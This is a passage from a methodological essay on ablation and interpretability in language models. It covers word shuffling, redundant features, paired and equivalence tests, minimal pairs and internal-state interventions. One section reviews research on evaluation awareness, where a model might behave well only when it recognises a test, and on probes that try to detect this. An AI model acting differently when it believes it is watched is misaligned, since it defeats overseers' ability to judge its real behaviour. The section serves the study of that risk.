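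Training a model on both original and edited text lets researchers ablate the model they want to explain, but it may change what the model relies on. On a question-answering task, Hase and colleagues looked for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. With a random search, the reduction averaged 55.78 points in ordinary models and 31.62 in models also trained on edited text. They attribute such differences to the ordinary models' unfamiliarity with edited text. Training with missing words could also have made the second group depend less on any particular word.

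### Shuffled novels and shuffled chatbot answers

Shuffling the words pushed Flan-T5-xl below the support vector machine in the literary study, but Sun, Yin and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). They collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and fine-tuned a classifier to tell which model had written each one. They did the same for four base models, which are pre-trained but not trained as assistants. For each edit, such as shuffling, they trained a new classifier on the edited text.

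| Text used for training and testing | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Without special characters | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Without special characters, words shuffled | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Without special characters, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |

"Special characters" covers punctuation, formatting symbols and extra spaces. The shuffled texts already lacked these, and shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only a further 6.2 points for the chat models and 7.1 for the base models. Shuffling the letters removed most of the usable information, and retraining could not recover it. Sun and colleagues conclude that special characters and word order are not essential for telling the models apart. For special characters, this conclusion fits the chat models better than the base models, where removing them lowered accuracy by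 11.9 points.

It is tempting to credit retraining with the whole difference between the two studies, but they differ in many other ways:

| | Hicke and Mimno | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text for the shuffling test | Normal | Shuffled |
| Classes | 27 authors or 5 genres | 5 chat models or 4 base models |
| Length of each text | One sentence of 20 to 50 words | Whole answers, with little gain in accuracy beyond 256 tokens |
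| Training texts per class | 1,080 for authors, 1,600 for genres | 10,000 |
| Main test | Sentences from withheld novels | New texts from the same collection of prompts |
| Punctuation | Still attached to the shuffled words | Removed before shuffling |

Text length alone could explain a good deal. Suppose that each word provides the same small amount of independent evidence about which of two writers produced a text. If a classifier is right 71% of the time with 30 words, it would be right 94% of the time with 250. Word choice may therefore be nearly sufficient for classifying a long answer, with word order adding little, while a classifier given a single sentence may need all the available evidence, including word order.

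The signal in chat models' text also differs from the signal in novelists' prose. ChatGPT often uses "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tends to use phrases such as "according to" and "based on". Most of these words remain recognisable after shuffling. A simple classifier using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words reached 85.5% on the chat models. Few novelists have a verbal habit that is as obvious and appears in most of their sentences.

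We therefore can't work out from the contrast between the studies how much of Flan-T5-xl's loss of accuracy came from unfamiliar text, but the contrast does show that a language model fine-tuned on shuffled text can classify it well. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune Flan-T5-xl on shuffled sentences from the same novels. If it then matched or beat the support vector machine, the gap between its accuracy on normal and shuffled text would be a fairer estimate of what word order adds to word choice.

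That experiment would tell us about the novels, but not whether the original Flan-T5-xl had learned little from individual words or had only failed to apply what it learned to scrambled text. A retrained model could do well in either case.

The output correction of Sridhar and colleagues might help here, because it leaves the original model unchanged. If adjusting the model's scores for the 27 authors restored much of the accuracy on shuffled sentences, the model must still have extracted useful evidence from the words. If the adjustment restored nothing, both explanations would remain possible, since the confusion could have arisen before the output.

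### What shuffled text still contains

Earlier research on word order retrained models more drastically, by shuffling the pre-training text itself. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) includes grammar tests on which word order matters a lot, despite its deliberately scrambled subtitle, "Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little". When a relative clause separated a subject from its verb, the model pre-trained on normal text preferred the correct verb form 90.0% of the time. Four models pre-trained on shuffled text did so only 60% to 67% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

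The effect of shuffling therefore depends on the task. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) tested similar models on analogies and found that those pre-trained on shuffled text did only slightly better or slightly worse than those pre-trained on normal text. It lists three possible explanations for such results: the task may not need word order, the models may not rely heavily on it, or the shuffling may preserve essential information about order. None of these has been widely confirmed yet.

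The third explanation is easiest to see when researchers shuffle short groups of words instead of single words. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) compares training text shuffled this way with stimuli from a study of human readers. In that study, the brain's language network responded similarly to normal sentences and to shuffled sentences that kept local relationships between words. Hicke and Mimno shuffled whole sentences word by word, so much less local order would have survived.

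Word order may also be recoverable from the words themselves. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure that searches for the most probable order of a set of words according to a language model. They found that the words of an English sentence or phrase can rarely be rearranged to say something substantially different, which helps to explain why a classifier that relies on content might lose little from shuffling. Style can depend more on word order, because an author chooses between orders that mean the same thing. Dickens wrote "taking up a dim and dirty lamp", but "taking a dirty and dim lamp up" would have meant the same. Shuffling would erase any such preference, which could otherwise help to identify him.

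## What an unchanged accuracy shows

Hicke and Mimno's claim that capitals and punctuation do not indicate genre depends mainly on the fourth premise, that a model does not rely on a feature if its accuracy stays the same without it. This premise can be false even with unlimited test sentences and an edit that removes the feature and changes nothing else.

### Two features that always occur together

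Suppose a classifier gives each text the score

$$s=3a+3b-2$$

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Here *a* is 1 if the text has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, and *b* does the same for a second feature. Suppose also that the two always occur together, as opening and closing quotation marks nearly always do. Every text then scores either 4 or −2. Removing one feature from a "yes" text lowers its score to 1, which is still a "yes", so testing each feature separately shows no loss of accuracy for either. Removing both lowers the score to −2 and flips every "yes" to "no".

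Accuracy does not reflect the effect because the classifier's answer depends only on whether the score is above or below zero. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic formula, removing one feature lowers the probability of "yes" from 98% to 73%. The counterfactual definition compares probabilities, so by that definition the classifier relies on both features.

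Recording probabilities would not help if the second feature added nothing once the first was present. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a system like this, which outputs 1 if either of two internal copies of its input is 1. An explanation that mentions only one of the copies predicts every output correctly, whichever copy it mentions. Preferring the shortest explanation does not help to choose between the two.

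Shapley values again give credit to both features. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the feature added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets one half. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) treats an equal split as correct when either of two features is enough, and generates such inputs to test explanation methods.

But the Shapley values don't show how the features combine. If the constant is −4 instead of −2, the classifier answers "yes" only when both features are present. Whichever feature is added second now changes the answer, so each feature again gets one half.

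| Features in the text | 3*a* + 3*b* − 2 | 3*a* + 3*b* − 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4, yes | 2, yes |
| Only one | 1, yes | −1, no |
| Neither | −2, no | −4, no |
| Shapley value of each feature | ½ | ½ |

Editing texts can distinguish these two classifiers. Removing one feature from a "yes" text changes only the second classifier's answer, and adding one feature to a "no" text changes only the first's. Both edits create texts with one feature but not the other, which never occurred in training, so the training data does not determine how a classifier handles them. For example, a classifier that used 6*a* − 2 would ignore *b* but give every text in the data the same score as 3*a* + 3*b* − 2.

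*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) makes a related distinction between an input a system does not use and one it does not need. The classifier with the score 3*a* + 3*b* − 2 uses *a*, but does not need it if *b* is present whenever *a* is. The paper warns that removing a feature may preserve a model's decisions on a benchmark but change them on other inputs the model has to handle.

In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet found this kind of simultaneous redundancy among the components of a large language model. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes something close to it in a language model with a specially designed layer. Switching off one unit that distinguishes function words from content words barely changed the model's predictions. Removing the direction that represents this distinction, which removes it from every unit at once, did 148 times as much damage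 as removing a random direction of the same size. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models and concludes that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role.

### Redundancy in two text classifiers

The classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained to recognise chatbots show how much redundancy text can contain. Removing all special characters, including formatting, lowered accuracy on the five chat models by only two points. The researchers then kept only the markdown, the symbols that produce bold and italic text, headings, lists and code blocks, and replaced everything else with "xxx". A classifier trained on the result identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Formatting therefore contains a lot of information about which model wrote a text,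 but a classifier can get nearly all the information it needs from the words.

These figures come from retrained classifiers, so the original one may have used formatting heavily or hardly at all.

A loss of two points also looks small because the original classifier made so few mistakes. The error rate was 4.9% without special characters and 2.9% with them, so including them eliminated about 40% of the errors. The base models could be identified from formatting alone only 38.5% of the time, not far above chance, but removing special characters lowered accuracy on them by 11.9 points. Some of that loss probably came from punctuation and spacing. The base models' words were also less distinctive, so other features had more to contribute. The drop in accuracy thus measures what a feature adds to the rest of the text, which can be very different from how informative the feature is alone.

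Redundancy can also vary from text to text within one classifier. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, fine-tuned a model with 9 billion weights to choose among 24 diseases from a patient's description of about 30 words. He then wrote four descriptions himself and removed one clause at a time:

| Disease described | Clause with the largest effect | Probability before | Probability after |
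|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | "dry silvery scales peeling off" | above 99.99% | 0.12% |
| Arthritis | "painful swelling in my joints" | 98.69% | 8.18% |
| Malaria | "severe shaking chills" | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| Asthma | None had a measurable effect | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Without the silvery scales, the model was 99.59% confident that the patient had impetigo. While the scales were still there, removing any of the other psoriasis clauses, such as "itchy red rash", made practically no difference. The impetigo answer presumably rests on some of those clauses, so they were not irrelevant to the model.

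When a model's probability is close to 100%, a large change in its score can leave the probability almost unchanged, but that does not explain the contrast between psoriasis and malaria. In log-odds, which are not compressed near 100%, the score changed by about 16 for psoriasis when the text lost its mention of scales, and by about 0.7 for malaria when it lost its mention of chills.

According to Ahmed, the asthma and malaria predictions stayed the same because of the evidence in the remaining clauses. This is the most likely explanation, but he never removed two clauses together, so he did not test it. The model might have been responding to a word outside the clauses he removed. He also chose the four texts because their clauses were clearly separate, and he calls the results suggestive rather than conclusive. The results show that a single clause can decide the prediction in one text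 and that no single clause can in another, but they don't show how often either happens.

In Hicke and Mimno's genre task, the vocabulary of horror or science fiction could easily make up for missing punctuation. Llama might also rely on having memorised the passage. In either case, accuracy would stay the same even if punctuation affected the model's predictions on normal text.

### Predictions that change in both directions

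Accuracy is an average, so it does not change if an edit corrects as many predictions as it breaks. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings before benchmark questions. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 78.0% and changed by 0.0 points. To see what happened to individual questions, they measured

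$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

where *Δ*<sub>i</sub> is the change in the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly. This came to 4.3 points for GPT-4.1. On the tenth of the questions where the added text did the most harm, the chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 19.7 points.

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so *I* would be positive even if the added text had no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers to each question with and without the added text, estimated how much instability the sampling alone would produce, and subtracted it.

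Their experiment also shows that a changed prediction is not always evidence that the model relies on the feature being tested. The letter strings were irrelevant to the questions, and the edit removed nothing. Deleting punctuation could likewise change some genre predictions simply by disturbing the model. To attribute those changes to punctuation, a researcher would have to compare how many there are with how many an equally large random edit causes.

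*How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) also counts switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. When the researchers translated the label descriptions from English to Vietnamese, one classifier changed 930 predictions. Of these changes, 682 corrected an error, 151 introduced one, and 97 replaced one wrong label with another. A second classifier changed 2,266 predictions, 987 of them from one wrong label to another. Many such switches are possible in the author task, because Flan-T5-xl misclassifies about 76% of the sentences from withheld novels. Removing punctuation could change its prediction from Gissing to Hardy for hundreds of sentences by other authors without affecting its accuracy.

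A prediction is most likely to change when the model's top two choices were close. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of small edits to French text, divided correct answers into quarters by the size of the gap between those choices. For three sizes of the model Qwen3, between 83% and 96% of the answers that became wrong came from the quarter with the smallest gaps. If most predictions have a large gap, an edit can weaken nearly all of them without changing many labels.

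### How small a loss can the tests detect?

Even without redundancy or cancelling changes, a small test can miss a real loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculations for language models. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true value lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. With 300 genre sentences and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points. With 2,727 author sentences and an accuracy near 24%, it is 0.8.

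An ablation tests the same sentences before and after the edit, so a paired test can ignore those that are right both times or wrong both times. If *L* sentences go from right to wrong and *G* go from wrong to right, McNemar's test uses

$$z=\frac{L-G}{\sqrt{L+G}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. Suppose that removing punctuation switches a tenth of the answers between right and wrong and costs two points in both tasks. In the author task, this could mean 164 losses and 109 gains, giving *z* = 3.3. In the genre task, it would mean 18 losses and 12 gains, giving *z* = 1.1. The same effect would be highly significant for authors and indistinguishable from chance for genres.

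| If a tenth of answers switch | Authors | Genres |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from withheld novels | 2,727 | 300 |
| Standard error of the change in accuracy | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Chance of detecting a two-point loss | 91% | 19% |
| Smallest loss with an 80% chance of detection | 1.7 points | 5.1 points |

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard-sized test sets in language research are often too small to reliably detect the effects that papers report as significant.

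The calculations above also treat sentences as independent, although sentences from one novel share a narrator, a subject and a period. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for similarities within groups. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. For the novels, a correlation of just 0.05 between sentences from the same book would raise the standard error of the accuracy from 0.8 to 2.0 points for authors and from 2.9 to 5.7 for genres. For an ablation, the relevant correlation is between changes in how sentences from the same book are classified. If deleting quotation marks mainly affects books with a lot of dialogue, the result depends heavily on which five books the researchers withheld.

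Paired tests require both models' predictions for every item, which researchers do not always keep. Ahmed's fine-tuned model made 11 errors on 240 test cases, while a word-counting classifier made 3. He could not run a paired test because he had not saved the fine-tuned model's individual predictions. The *p*-value would be about 0.008 if the fine-tuned model had also missed all three cases that the word-counting classifier missed, but about 0.06 if the two shared no errors.

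Scoring probabilities instead of labels would make a test more sensitive. In an example by Miller, the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scoring only the most likely answer triples the variance. Flan-T5-xl assigns a probability to each token of an author's or genre's name, so researchers could calculate how much an edit lowers the probability of the correct label. This calculation would reveal the invented classifier's fall from 98% to 73%.

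### Does punctuation matter for authors but not for genres?

Hicke and Mimno would need to test the difference between the two changes in accuracy before concluding that removing punctuation affects the two tasks differently. A significant result in one task and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the effects differ.

Suppose the loss was two points for authors and zero for genres, with a tenth of the answers switching in each task. The standard error of the difference combines both errors:

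$$\sqrt{0.6^2+1.8^2}\approx1.9$$

The difference is then about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a larger one roughly 30% of the time. If accuracy on genres did not change, accuracy on authors would have to fall by about 3.8 points for the difference between the two changes to be significant. That is nearly a sixth of the model's accuracy on authors, which is hard to reconcile with a "slight" drop.

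The best argument for the contrast is that it appeared in several models. If the chance errors of the four Flan-T5 models and Llama were independent, averaging a two-point difference over all five would make it significant. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the questions on which different models became better or worse, which partly supports this argument. But the Flan-T5 models are closely related, and all five models classified the same damaged sentences. Using more models also cannot make up for having only one withheld novel per genre.

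The claim that punctuation does not indicate genre needs a different kind of test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) emphasises that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin they consider negligible, such as two points either way. The usual procedure, TOST, runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

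If a tenth of the answers switched and genre accuracy did not change at all, that interval would run from −3 to +3 points. The genre test therefore could not rule out a two-point loss, even though a loss of that size would count as an effect in the author test. The number of sentences needed for an 80% chance of passing, when the true change is zero, is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

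where *d* is the share of answers that switch and *m* is the margin. With *d* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.02, this gives 2,141 sentences, about seven times as many as the study had. (Singh's own formula has 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives smaller numbers but only a 60% chance of passing.)

The margin has to suit the question. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of ten points. Four models showed statistically significant differences between the languages, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all four passed the equivalence test. A ten-point margin would be too wide for studying punctuation, where the whole effect may be two points. Researchers should also choose the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a margin calculated afterwards only as a bound on the effects the data exclude, and calls the result inconclusive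 if that bound is too wide to be useful.

Even if the genre classifier passed a strict equivalence test, this would show only that it can do without punctuation. It might still use punctuation when it is present. The invented classifier would pass such a test with either one of its features removed.

All these tests also take the trained model as given, and another training run could produce a model that uses different features. On the invented data, one run could end with 3*a* + 3*b* − 2 and another with 6*a* − 2. Removing *a* would change no predictions in the first model but would turn every "yes" into a "no" in the second. The results of real training runs can also differ by more than the noise in the test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares pairs of language models that differ only in their random seed and finds a significant difference in prediction error for one of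 two designs. In Singh's experiments, changing the random sample of text used to calibrate two compression methods was enough to reverse which one scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

Fine-tuning Flan-T5-xl five times on each task would show how much the effect of removing punctuation varies between runs. If the drop in accuracy for authors appeared in every run, that would be good evidence that models of this kind usually come to depend on punctuation, or on something else the edit removes with it. For genres, five runs would average out the randomness of training, but the test would still contain only 300 sentences from five books.

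## Designs that separate one feature from another

When two features always occur together in a model's training data, testing on more text of the same kind can't show which one the model uses. Researchers need texts that have one feature without the other.

### Crossing format with context

Safety researchers have encountered this problem when studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, the test would not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers look for this ability by training linear probes on a model's internal states to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. The probes can be very accurate, but benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, often with lettered options, and a probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

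Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the context and the format independently, using four groups of prompts:

| Format | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Users' messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Conversational | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning | Users' original messages |

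The users' messages had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected messages to match the questions' lengths. The rewriting also mistakenly added answers to some messages. The standard probe classed 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the added answers had hidden part of the effect.

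The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and users' original messages, as in earlier studies. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted context. Both used the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

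| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Users' messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on crossed data | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned the benchmark's format. Rewriting users' messages in an academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on the probe, so it was not responding to formality.

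Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise context, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also describes the crossed training as recovering a genuine context signal. This conclusion is less secure than the one about the standard probe. Each group comes from its own source, and the second probe was tested on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's rewriting without finding anything they share with other evaluations or other ordinary messages.

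If each group forms a compact cluster of points and the four centres lie at the corners of a square, a flat boundary can separate the groups by format or by context, but it cannot separate one diagonal pair from the other. Llama's internal states have 4,096 dimensions, however, so the centres are unlikely to lie in one plane, and a flat boundary can then separate any two groups from the other two. A good control would be to train a probe on the diagonal division, separating benchmark questions and users' original messages from the other two groups. If that probe were as accurate as the second probe, the second probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that Llama represents context.

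The MuTual result is also suspiciously good. A single line of dialogue contains little to indicate a test, and Devbunova calls this group an approximation. Neither probe classed any of 920 prompts from the safety tests AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations. Either Llama can't distinguish these prompts from real requests, or the second probe doesn't detect evaluations in general. Testing the second probe on new sources for all four groups would be more informative, as Hicke and Mimno did when they tested their classifiers on withheld novels.

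The results could also differ in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that models with fewer than 5 billion weights relied mainly on a prompt's format to identify evaluations, while those with around 12 billion used context more.

### Later tests of evaluation probes

Another way to keep format out of a probe is to build it from prompts that differ only in context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs in which one prompt indicated a real user and the other an evaluator. They averaged the difference between the internal states *h* for the two prompts:

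$$v=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl[h(x_i^{\text{user}})-h(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\bigr]$$

This direction separated benchmark prompts from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7 at its best layer in all six models tested. Random directions served as a control. Heidari and colleagues then pushed the internal states of four models towards the evaluator side while they generated text. In three of them, this raised a judge's score for comments about being tested by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which is evidence that the direction can influence output. Pushing the other way had less effect.

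They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect mainly surface features, because the prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic. But they acknowledge that their test prompts differ in all three. If the direction partly overlaps with a difference in style, that overlap counts as success in the test.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how serious this can be. On 400 prompts that several earlier studies had used to score such probes, a classifier that only counted words separated tests from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.993. Directions built with randomly switched labels, which contain no information about evaluation, reached 70% to 116% of the scores that one of those studies published.

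Noël also paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of indicating ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Each of the 36 combinations gave a different direction. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between a model's score and its size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the correlation was positive, and the choice of wording could produce either result.

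Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. To find out what would make a comparison of models more reliable, Noël used a formula from the theory of educational and psychological tests:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{M}{M+\dfrac{W}{k}+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{R}{kn}}$$

The result is near 1 when the scores mostly reflect real differences between models. *M* is the variance between models, *W* the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, *T* the variance from models responding differently to different sets of test items, and *R* the remaining variance. *k* is the number of wordings and *n* the number of sets of items. With one wording and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates rest on four models, but reliability was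 also low in two other model families. Noël criticizes the measurement but leaves open whether models represent being evaluated.

The same reasoning applies to ablation. Using a STOP marker is only one of many ways to remove a pronoun, and testing more sentences can't show how much the result depends on that choice.

Some newer probes have stricter controls in their training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained six probes on sentences in which models mentioned being tested and on other sentences matched for length and format. The training and test data came from different prompts.

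### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single feature. If both texts read naturally, comparing them avoids the unnatural text that markers and shuffled words produce. For example, Dickens put an unusual colon in "said Mrs. Sowerberry: taking up a dim and dirty lamp". Changing it to a comma keeps every word and the boundary between the clauses. If the probability of "Charles Dickens" then falls, the classifier responds to the choice between these two marks. The researcher could also change a comma to a colon in a sentence by Trollope and check whether the probability of Dickens rises.

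Even a change this small may affect the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. A researcher can change a feature only by changing particular words, and the model may react to those words or to almost any change in the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 919 medical questions and swapped the patient's gender. The model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases, but it also changed in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

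They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens. The shares need to match because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. For one medical question, the proportion of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. Using this comparison, they re-examined a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, none of them for gender.

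A method this strict might miss real effects, so Yang, Levy and colleagues tested it on edits whose effects they could predict. When they swapped the gender words and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller of two models changed its answer 87% of the time. Making the patient a year older almost never changed its answer to that question. A test of punctuation could include similar checks, such as a classifier trained on a task that requires punctuation.

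They also measured the direction of an effect, using the regression

$$\Delta_i=\beta d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where Δ is the change in the model's score, *d* is +1 or −1 for the two directions of the swap, *β* is the average effect and *ε* is noise. In biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. In the larger of the two models they used here, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. A test based on labels alone would have suggested that gender hardly mattered.

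Paraphrases are a poor baseline for an author classifier because rewording a sentence by Dickens changes the style the classifier is supposed to recognise. Yang, Levy and colleagues themselves say the right baseline depends on the task. A better baseline for testing the colon would be an equally small change to another punctuation mark in the same sentence.

Language models can write minimal pairs with little effort, but the pairs need checking. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes typical faults, including returning the text unchanged, simply adding "not", and adding material that conflicts with the rest of the text. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators judged 91.3% of a model's edits to research papers plausible but only 79.4% minimal. A program can list every token that differs between two versions, and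 readers who don't know which is the original can judge whether both sound natural.

### Changing internal states

Changing a model's internal states instead of its input avoids damage to words and punctuation, but it requires an equally careful control.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for parts of a model that respond specifically to grammatical errors. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that translate an internal state into a long list of mostly inactive units. Using BLiMP's pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, they found the units that were more active for the unacceptable ones. They then set these units to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random units. If the selected units represent grammatical errors, three things should be true at the same layer:

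| Prediction | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the units makes faulty sentences more probable | Their log-likelihood rises, and by more than with random units |
| It spares well-formed sentences | Their average log-likelihood changes by less than 0.05, with no significant difference from random units |
| It affects faulty sentences more than well-formed ones | After zeroing, the faulty sentence's log-likelihood minus the well-formed one's is positive on average, and higher than with random units |

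The first prediction held in 59 of the 78 combinations of six models and 13 grammatical phenomena. All three predictions held in only one combination, in GPT-2. If only the first prediction had been tested, every model would have appeared to have units for grammatical errors. Hardy and Padó conclude that many of the selected units encode a sentence's general fluency.

Their joint test is a good example for other studies, but two of the criteria don't quite match the predictions. In the test of number agreement between determiners and nouns, zeroing the selected units in GPT-2 raised the log-likelihood of incorrect sentences by 0.185 and that of correct ones by 0.046. The increase was four times as large for the incorrect sentences, but the result failed the third criterion because GPT-2 still preferred the correct ones. A better measure would be the difference between the two increases.

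The second criterion treats any significant difference from random units as a failure. Irregular past participles, such as "broken", failed it even though zeroing the selected units changed the well-formed sentences less than zeroing random units did (0.016 against 0.029). An equivalence test with a fixed margin would be fairer. The negative result may still hold after these corrections, because some effects were barely selective. For subject-verb agreement, the changes were 0.263 for faulty sentences and 0.229 for correct ones.

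The choice of control matters too. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with most sentences, so removing it may do little damage even if removing any meaningful direction would do a lot. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used a stricter control in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. They averaged the internal states of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". Because the meanings differ, the average should mostly retain the syntax. For meaning, they averaged the internal states of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed these averages from the original sentences' states, using the same kind of projection as amnesic probing, and compared the effect with that of removing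 the averages of other sentences.

| Direction removed | Sentence structure identified | Paraphrase among the top three matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Its own syntactic average | 10% | 90% |
| Another syntactic average | 81% | 85% |
| Its own semantic average | 85% | 66% |
| Another semantic average | 85% | 83% |

Each removal damaged the matching property and left the other intact, which is much better evidence of separate encoding than a single drop in accuracy would be. The separation was incomplete, because on another measure, removing syntax made paraphrases less similar in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues didn't test how the removals affect the text that DeepSeek-V3 generates, so their results concern what its internal states contain and don't establish whether it relies on that information.

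### From a correlation to a causal test

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) describes a five-stage method for closing this gap. The researcher first writes down the hypotheses and what would count against them, then finds candidate units, intervenes on them, repeats the test under new conditions and measures how well they work in practice. Munigety applied the method to GPT-2 completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

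In the second stage, a sparse autoencoder had at least one unit for each of 16 names that was very active when that name was the answer and much less active when it was the other name. Switching off one of these units lowered GPT-2's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits, from 3.77, and had almost no effect on prompts with other answers. The units therefore had a specific causal effect. But the model still got 98% of the answers right with 15 of them switched off, so it must also have had other ways to find the name.

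Among the ten units that Munigety studied most closely, more selective units tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten points, this is not statistically significant (*p* is about 0.09), so it doesn't establish that selective units generally matter less. But it is a reason not to choose units by selectivity alone.

In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompts and found a problem that the earlier stages could not reveal. The units remained active for the right names, but the average effect of switching them off fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. A unit can thus remain a good indicator of a name while becoming less important to the answer. Similarly, a pronoun test on one set of novels would need repeating on others, even if attention to pronouns looked the same in all of them.

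### A better test of pronouns

Hicke and Mimno suggest that pronouns are important for recognising authors. To test this, a researcher would have to separate an author's use of pronouns from the choice of a first-person or third-person narrator. Some authors in their collection used both, such as Charlotte Brontë, who wrote *Jane Eyre* in the first person and *Shirley* in the third, and Stevenson, who wrote *Treasure Island* in the first and *The Black Arrow* in the third. But the collection has only three novels per author, and the test needs four, with one of each kind for training and another of each kind for testing. Dickens, for example, could supply *Great Expectations* and *Oliver Twist* for training and *David Copperfield* and *Hard Times* for testing. The sentences should come only from narration, since characters say "I" in every novel.

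The researcher would fine-tune two classifiers on sentences from the same novels. In the balanced training set, every author supplies equal numbers of first-person and third-person sentences, so the type of narrator does not predict the author. In the unbalanced set, first-person sentences make up 90% of the sample for half the authors and 10% for the other half. The researcher would then test both classifiers on the same balanced set of sentences from withheld novels.

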